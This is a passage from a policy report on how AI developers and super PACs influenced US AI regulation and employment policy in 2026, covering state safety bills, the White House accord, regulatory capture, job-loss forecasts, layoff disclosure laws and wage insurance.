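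Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to close general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) adds that the super PAC had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still held $34 million. The super PAC had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

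Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had little success in the November midterms. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts their total spending at $250 million, with $170 million from cryptocurrency, leaving about $80 million for AI. Most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races backed losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans AI super PACs supported lost, and that Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts".

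Public First had a strong incentive to describe the results that way. Democrats did well in the election generally, so Republicans backed by AI money may have lost for reasons unrelated to AI.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) expects companies to lobby harder against restraint as they become richer, partly because their leaders tend to believe in AI's benefits and stand to gain enormously from it. Companies might also use their models to persuade the public. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt AI development. But Barnett lists 15 ways governments could lose that ability and considers only four of them reversible, including company influence.

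### What developers asked for and what became law

Since 2023, developers have asked for rules of very different strength, and have often disagreed with one another.

| Proposal | Main supporters in the industry | Main opponents | Result | Who gained from the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences for powerful models, 2023 | OpenAI | IBM, among others | No law | Developers, which need no permission to train or release models |
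| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, cautiously, after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | The governor vetoed it | Large developers, which avoided new duties and liability |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | Industry groups | Law | Slightly, companies that already published safety policies |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic; OpenAI once the governor signed it | Industry groups, Leading the Future | Law, after the governor had it softened | The same companies |
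| Federal testing with power to block releases, June 2026 | Anthropic | Trump, who opposes new federal legislation | No law so far | Developers that would have had to delay or withdraw a model |
| Slower development, September 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Musk | Meta, Nvidia, Trump | A voluntary accord without limits on pace | Nvidia, and developers trying to catch up |

In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to withdraw a licence. OpenAI could easily have afforded a licence, so critics saw the proposal as a barrier to newcomers. It was never adopted. In 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the danger, or about which rules suited OpenAI, which by then had stronger competitors.

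SB 1047 would have applied to developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. They would have had to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and they could have been sued over catastrophic harm. Anthropic asked for changes, including one to stop the state from suing over poor precautions before any harm had happened. The legislature made several of them, and Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that safety rules should come from the federal government. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

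California passed SB 53 a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but they do not need approval to release a model. The RAISE Act has similar aims. Anthropic already published a safety framework, so these laws required little new from it while obliging less open competitors to publish one too. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had described this motive, saying that a company may want its existing practices written into law so that competitors must match them.

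OpenAI expressed support for the RAISE Act when the governor signed it, while Brockman was helping to fund a network that campaigned against the act's sponsor, Bores. Brockman can spend his own money as he likes, but legislators could reasonably doubt how much OpenAI's support was worth.

Amodei writes that Anthropic also helped pass a transparency law in Illinois, SB 315, and that transparency was the right request while the exact risks were unclear. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules. He proposed that outside testers examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that speeds up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block or reverse the model's release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

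According to The Decoder, the proposal would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop developers from picking the most lenient one. Congress could override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict. Leading the Future, by contrast, wants to block state rules. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposal would revive accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance or was using fear as marketing.

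Karpf made the first of these accusations about Amodei's September plan. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that each part of the plan helps Anthropic, which was ahead in the AI race and could drop any part that got in its way. He also objects that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, when the Federal Trade Commission could already enforce the law more aggressively. But in the plan, Amodei asked for mandatory outside evaluators, which is more than self-regulation.

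Overall, developers have been much more successful at avoiding strict rules than at obtaining them. Proposals for licensing and compulsory testing did not become law, and the laws that passed mainly require companies to disclose information. If industry has captured AI policy, it has probably done so by keeping the rules weak, as most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared. But a slow Congress and a governor with his own doubts could have produced the same outcome without any lobbying.

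### The political response since September 2026

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown almost at once. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* quotes him as saying that the United States was ahead of China, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

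China objected too, though it might have gained from an American slowdown. Amodei's essay had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world, and Beijing called this fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Describing China's success as a threat makes it harder to recruit China to a joint slowdown. Anthropic's support for restricting chip exports to China gives Beijing more reason to distrust its motives, because the restrictions hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

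Amodei kept trying to persuade Trump. Open Magazine's *Trump to Meet AI Leaders as Amodei, Altman Call for Slower Development* mentions a private dinner between the two, which Amodei declined to discuss. On 29 September Trump met the heads of the main AI companies at the White House. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that before the meeting he said the United States "rejects" any global attempt to regulate AI.

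Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump at the meeting. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to introduce strong internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the results. Some were already doing parts of this. The accord said that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws" over time.

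Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson considered earlier congressional proposals obsolete. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start", while Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

The outcome was closer to what Zuckerberg and Huang wanted than to what Amodei had asked for. Kinnard (2026), in *'We can't stifle it'*, describes Zuckerberg and Huang as stressing each company's responsibility for its own products. The accord left that responsibility with the companies and did not slow any of them down. But Trump had opposed restrictions before the meeting, so the two men may not have needed to persuade him.

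Trump later softened his tone. On 4 October he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). By early December, the change in tone had not produced a federal law.

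In Congress, some proposals went far beyond what developers had requested. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, published by Reason in November 2026, explains that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal department for AI. Casar later prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

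Neither ban has become law. Both would harm Anthropic and OpenAI commercially, since the companies use AI to develop their next models. If the companies' warnings helped inspire these bills, the warnings influenced policy in a way the companies would not have wanted, so this would not be regulatory capture.

### A rule that burdens its own sponsor

Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases is hard to explain as a commercial trick. The Trump administration was already in a dispute with the company, and the proposal might have let officials block its next model. Amodei asked for protections against political favouritism, but a company interested only in profit would be unlikely to rely on them.

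He had also made much the same request in July 2023, when Anthropic had barely begun to sell Claude and was not yet a market leader. He told the Senate that new models should have to pass safety tests before release, and compared them with cars and aeroplanes. This counts against the idea that Anthropic designed the proposal to protect its lead.

Still, a rule can hurt the company that backs it in one way and increase its profits overall. Suppose testing delays cost Anthropic $1 billion in sales but delay its competitors for longer, and customers tired of waiting for those competitors bring Anthropic $1.5 billion in new business. Anthropic would be $500 million better off.

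A company also risks little by asking for a strict rule that has no chance of passing. It gets credit for responsibility and carries on as before. Anthropic said it would put substantial money behind its June proposals, so one test of its commitment is whether it pays for a campaign to keep the blocking power in a bill when legislators want to remove it.

None of this settles whether the rule would be regulatory capture, which depends on its effect on the public as well as on the sponsor's motives. A company, whether sincere or cynical, could persuade Congress to pass a good law or a harmful one.

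### A rule that competitors cannot afford

Compulsory testing could put a startup out of business while costing Anthropic a trivial share of its revenue. If the tests cost every developer $20 million a year, Anthropic would spend 0.03% of its annual revenue of about $67 billion on them. A company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4%, and one with $100 million would spend 20%.

Legislators have tried to prevent this by exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from the main duties of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, points out that startups dispute whether such exemptions free them from the extra burden. Frazier also warns that expensive or vague safety standards could favour established companies and so concentrate power, a danger Amodei himself worries about.

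Anthropic's June proposal would exempt models trained with less than a set amount of computing power. This would probably protect most startups, because they build products on other companies' models or train small ones. A startup that crossed the threshold might have spent $1 billion on training, and $20 million of tests would add only 2% to that.

The rule might be harder on developers that publish their models for anyone to download. Anthropic runs Claude on servers it controls or rents and could withdraw a dangerous version within hours. A company that published its model could not get the copies back, so a regulator would have to be much surer that the model was safe before release. This stricter treatment would give Anthropic an advantage, particularly over some Chinese competitors, but it would reflect a real difference in risk.

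A rule that drives out competitors may still serve the public. Drug trials bankrupt some small companies, but few people would abolish them for that reason. Testing rules for AI would look like regulatory capture if they kept out companies with safe models when a cheaper test would have protected the public equally well. Governments could reduce that risk by paying for small developers' tests and by not letting the largest developers decide what the tests must cover.

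### How to tell influence from coincidence

Rules can follow warnings without being caused by them, because accidents prompt both. Suppose an AI accident happens in half of all years. Suppose also that companies issue warnings in 80% of years with an accident and 20% of years without one, while governments pass new rules in 40% of years with an accident and 10% of years without one. Even if governments ignored the warnings, they would pass rules in 34% of the years with a warning and 16% of the years without one.

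The White House accord has this problem. It came 17 days after Amodei's essay, but it also followed several attacks by AI agents and preceded an election in which AI was an issue. Its clause about stopping models from hacking could be a response to the attacks alone. Its clause about outside auditors resembles Amodei's request for evaluators, but people had been proposing AI audits for years.

SB 1047 provides better evidence of influence. Anthropic asked for specific changes in a public letter, the legislature made several of them within weeks, and no new accident would otherwise explain them. This shows that a developer changed the text of a bill. The governor vetoed the bill, so nobody will find out whether the changes served the public.

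Drafts, emails and records of meetings would provide more evidence of this kind. Influence would be the likely explanation if a clause appeared in a company's draft before it appeared in a bill, or if an official changed position after a meeting and gave the company's argument as the reason. Comparing states could also help, since legislators in California, New York and Illinois saw the same accidents. But companies lobby hardest where strict bills are likely to pass, so a simple comparison could make it look as if lobbying produces strict laws.

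It is hardest to explain why a law doesn't exist. If nobody introduces a bill, there are no amendments to compare, and a legislator who keeps quiet after seeing what happened to Bores is unlikely to say so. Interviews with legislators who considered a bill and then dropped it would be more useful than the total companies spent.

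## Influence on employment policy

The political influence of job forecasts is easier to trace than that of warnings about control, because legislators often quote a number when they introduce a bill. Politicians have used Amodei's May 2025 forecast to argue for reporting rules, a shorter working week and a new tax. Quoting the forecast shows that they found it useful, but they might have proposed the same policies without it.

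### The forecast in official texts

In October 2025, Sanders's staff on the Senate's labour committee published *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*. They named Amodei and accurately repeated his warning about "the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs". They also asked ChatGPT which tasks in the government's job descriptions AI and automation could do, and concluded that nearly 100 million American jobs, about 60% of the total, could disappear in ten years. The estimate treats exposure to AI and automation as job loss, so it counts 40% of registered nurses as replaced. The staff conceded that "no one knows exactly what will happen".

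The report, which has no legal force, used these figures to recommend a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations and many other measures, such as a ban on stock buybacks. Sanders had introduced a bill for a 32-hour week in March 2024, 14 months before Amodei's forecast, so the forecast gave him another argument for a policy he already supported.

A month later, Hawley said that "experts project AI could drive unemployment up to 10-20%" within five years, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025). He did not name the experts, but the figures match Amodei's. Attributing the forecast to "experts" makes it sound more disinterested than attributing it to the head of a company that sells AI.

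Senators Hawley and Warner announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report AI's effects on their jobs every quarter. According to Workplace Privacy Report, the data would cover hiring and unfilled roles as well as layoffs. Data on hiring matters because employers seem to have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. The Senate sent the bill to committee on the day they introduced it, and a House version followed in June 2026.

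Amodei's forecast was being cited in a stronger form by August 2026, when Representative Greg Casar proposed taxing large AI companies to pay for public jobs, at a rate that would rise with unemployment. His office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) credits Amodei with predicting "unemployment levels not seen since the Great Depression". Unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, so this describes only the top of Amodei's range.

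Congress has passed none of these bills. Any that it doesn't pass by 3 January 2027, when its two-year term ends, will lapse.

FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Commits $200M to AI Labour Market Research* reports that a British government adviser has challenged the technology industry's "catastrophe narrative" about jobs. The adviser's remarks don't bind the government, but they show that such forecasts can also provoke official scepticism.

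### State rules on layoff notices

States have gone further than Congress, though the forecasts' influence on them is less obvious. California's SB 951, which Newsom signed in September 2026, will require employers from July 2027 to disclose when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that labour unions sponsored the bill and that its author, state senator Eloise Gómez Reyes, argued that workers "deserve to know" when AI could affect their jobs. A Connecticut law with a similar aim has been in force since October.

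New York has asked employers since 2025 whether AI contributed to a layoff, and in the first year none said it had. Yet Giella also reports that US employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts between January and November 2026, 21% of the total. New York has about 6% of the country's jobs, so its proportional share would be roughly 8,500 of those cuts.

Some of the announced job cuts would be too small to require a notice to the government, and some companies may announce cuts they never make. But AI washing, in which companies blame AI for cuts made for other reasons, may also inflate the number of cuts attributed to AI in announcements. The notice forms may understate AI's role, because ticking the box for AI can only attract attention from officials.

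New York's legislature has passed a broader bill, the AI Labor Information Act, which would require companies with more than 50 employees to report each year on jobs they cut, created or chose not to refill because of AI. Its sponsors were still urging the governor to sign it in late August, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

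### What developers propose, and who would pay

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic (2026) matches policies to three levels of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and higher than any past peak. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published in April, calls its own ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

| Aim | Anthropic | OpenAI | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
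| Help people who take lower-paid work | Wage insurance, starting now | Wage insurance that expands when disruption passes a threshold | The government, in Anthropic's plan; OpenAI's summary doesn't specify |
| Keep people in their jobs | Tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy staff | Incentives modelled on research tax credits | Taxpayers, through lost revenue |
| Support people if losses last | Possibly a basic income or shares in AI companies | A public wealth fund that pays citizens | See below |

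Anthropic lists taxes on capital gains, consumption and the use of AI as possible responses to lasting job losses, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies". Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI suggests higher taxes on top capital gains, corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly a tax on automated labour. AI companies would also contribute to OpenAI's proposed public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

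The taxes on these lists would divide the burden differently. A consumption tax would fall partly on people who had lost their jobs, while OpenAI's taxes would fall mainly on investors and companies. Neither developer gives a rate, so nobody can calculate what either company would pay. Both would have the public pay for much of the early help, with the largest contributions from AI companies coming later, if they prove necessary.

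Anthropic has committed $350 million, about two days of its current revenue, to research on employment policy and a fellowship programme. OpenAI has offered research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million of credit for using its models.

Casar's bill would make AI companies pay immediately. Its supporters want the tax to save jobs by making automation less attractive. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Calls for AI Taxes to Protect Safety Nets* reports OpenAI's argument that taxes on automation could protect social programmes without slowing AI adoption. These aims conflict because a tax saves jobs only if it persuades employers not to automate, and it then raises less money. A commentary in Fortune (2026) recommends keeping taxes simple, not singling out an industry, and spending any unexpected revenue from existing taxes prudently.

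### How wage insurance works

Wage insurance tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Suppose an accounts clerk loses a $60,000 job and finds one that pays $45,000, and the insurance covers half the difference for two years. In the first year she receives $7,500, which brings her income to $52,500. In the second year her pay rises to $51,000, so she receives $4,500.

The scheme has cost the government $12,000. But if it led her to start work four months earlier, the government might have saved $8,000 in unemployment benefits and collected $3,000 in extra income tax, recovering most of the cost. Anthropic cites American research in which wage insurance paid for itself in this way, but acknowledges that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

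Amodei describes a version that pays the whole difference. The clerk would have $60,000 whichever job she took, so she would have little financial reason to choose the better-paid one while the insurance lasted. Covering only part of the difference, or capping the payments as Anthropic proposes, reduces this problem.

The scheme suits temporary displacement because it assumes that there is another job to take and that pay will recover. If AI permanently removed most clerical work, the clerk might find only a $30,000 job with no prospect of a rise. The insurance would pay her $15,000 a year for two years, after which she would be left with half her old income. If she found no job, she would get nothing. Permanent payments would support people indefinitely according to what they used to earn, which Anthropic considers hard to justify. In its worst scenario, Anthropic would still extend wage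 insurance, but alongside support for people without work.

### Whether forecasts weaken workers

In *Weaponizing AGI*, an article for Tech Policy Press, Luka (2025) argues that talk of an imminent, hugely capable AI makes AI washing easier. Luka's examples include the US government's mass dismissals, which had political motives, and a hiring freeze for engineers at the software company Salesforce, which investors had been pressing to raise profits.

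Forecasts of job losses could also weaken the bargaining position of workers who keep their jobs. Suppose a call-centre worker earns $40,000 and her employer would pay up to $44,000 to keep her. She might hold out for $43,000 if she expects to be hard to replace, but accept no rise if she thinks AI will take her job next year. Her employer would then save $3,000 even if the forecast is wrong.

One reply is that a warning can help workers bargain if it comes before the job losses. They can ask for retraining, notice or limits on automation, and unions have campaigned for the new rules in California and New York. This works only if workers think they can still influence what happens, so calling the losses inevitable does more harm than calling them possible. Amodei says that AI "could" eliminate entry-level jobs and that he warns people so they can adapt. But Luka's article leaves out "entry-level"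 when it repeats his forecast, and an employee who hears that version has more reason to give in.

Employers might have made the same cuts without the forecasts. Luka's examples can't rule this out, since the government and Salesforce both had other motives. The forecasts may have affected how employers explained the cuts more than how many jobs they cut, though a good excuse can make a cut easier to carry out.

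Luka also feared that enthusiasm for future AI would become an excuse to neglect workers today, and cited a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 that July, and states have since passed new protections.

### Whether withdrawing forecasts would leave workers unprotected

If developers stopped predicting large job losses, legislators might lose interest in protections that workers could still need. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* warns that overreacting could waste resources, while preparing too little could leave workers without support.

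But developers shouldn't repeat a forecast they no longer believe just because it helps a good cause. If the forecast publicly fails, opponents can use the failure against the protections too. The pressure for protections also continued after Altman admitted his mistake in May 2026. Casar introduced his bill in August, California passed its law in September, and Senator Ron Wyden proposed longer unemployment benefits in October. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that Wyden cited Americans' "looming fear of AI job losses" rather than a number from a developer. Earlier forecasts may have contributed to that fear, but it no longer depends on executives repeating them.

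### Why the main result has been measurement

GovAI found six bills about AI's effects on jobs that members of Congress introduced in the year to March 2026. They mainly proposed collecting data and supporting training. MeriTalk describes one that would set up a commission to deliver two reports over 13 months.

Measurement is easy to agree on because legislators can vote for it whether they believe Amodei or Huang. It also costs little and takes nothing from the companies. OpenAI's larger ideas would become politically viable only after severe disruption, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), but unemployment is only 4%.

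Developers have supported limited efforts to measure AI's effect on jobs. In April 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the Workforce Transparency Act (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Budd Introduce Legislation to Collect Data on AI's Impact, Guide Lawmakers*, 2026). Companies would choose whether to share data about their use of AI, so those with the most embarrassing figures could withhold them. Two months later, Anthropic asked for reporting requirements that would also apply to itself.

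Training is popular for similar reasons, but it achieves less than its popularity suggests. An Anthropic review of 56 randomised American studies found that offering someone a training place costs about $13,000 and raises their earnings by about $1,000 a year. The government recovers more than half of the cost through taxes and lower benefits. The gain is worthwhile for some workers, but it would not make up for losing a profession.

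### Policy that does not depend on the forecast

When forecasts may be wrong in either direction, governments can start early on measures that take years to build and prepare others to take effect when needed. Many states' unemployment systems run on old computers and took months to deliver emergency benefits during the pandemic. Replacing these systems would help in any recession, whether or not AI caused it.

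Wyden's bill would automatically allow up to 52 weeks of unemployment benefits once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the current standard of up to 26. If Amodei is wrong, this part of the bill would cost almost nothing until an ordinary recession, when the unemployed would need the help anyway.

OpenAI's proposed trigger is based on measures of displacement by AI, so officials would have to decide why people had lost their jobs. New York's forms show that this can go badly. Wyden and Anthropic avoid that question by using the unemployment rate. But if the 8.5% threshold applied nationally, about 7.5 million more people would have to be unemployed before the longer benefits began, so AI could displace several million workers without triggering them. Under Casar's tax, AI companies would pay more even in a recession that had nothing to do with AI.

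An unemployment trigger also works badly for young people, the group with the strongest evidence of harm. Graduates who have never been hired usually can't claim unemployment insurance, because it requires a work history. Anthropic proposes monthly payments for people who can't find a first job, but only once unemployment reaches about 10%. A second trigger, based on employment among people in their early twenties, could start those payments sooner.
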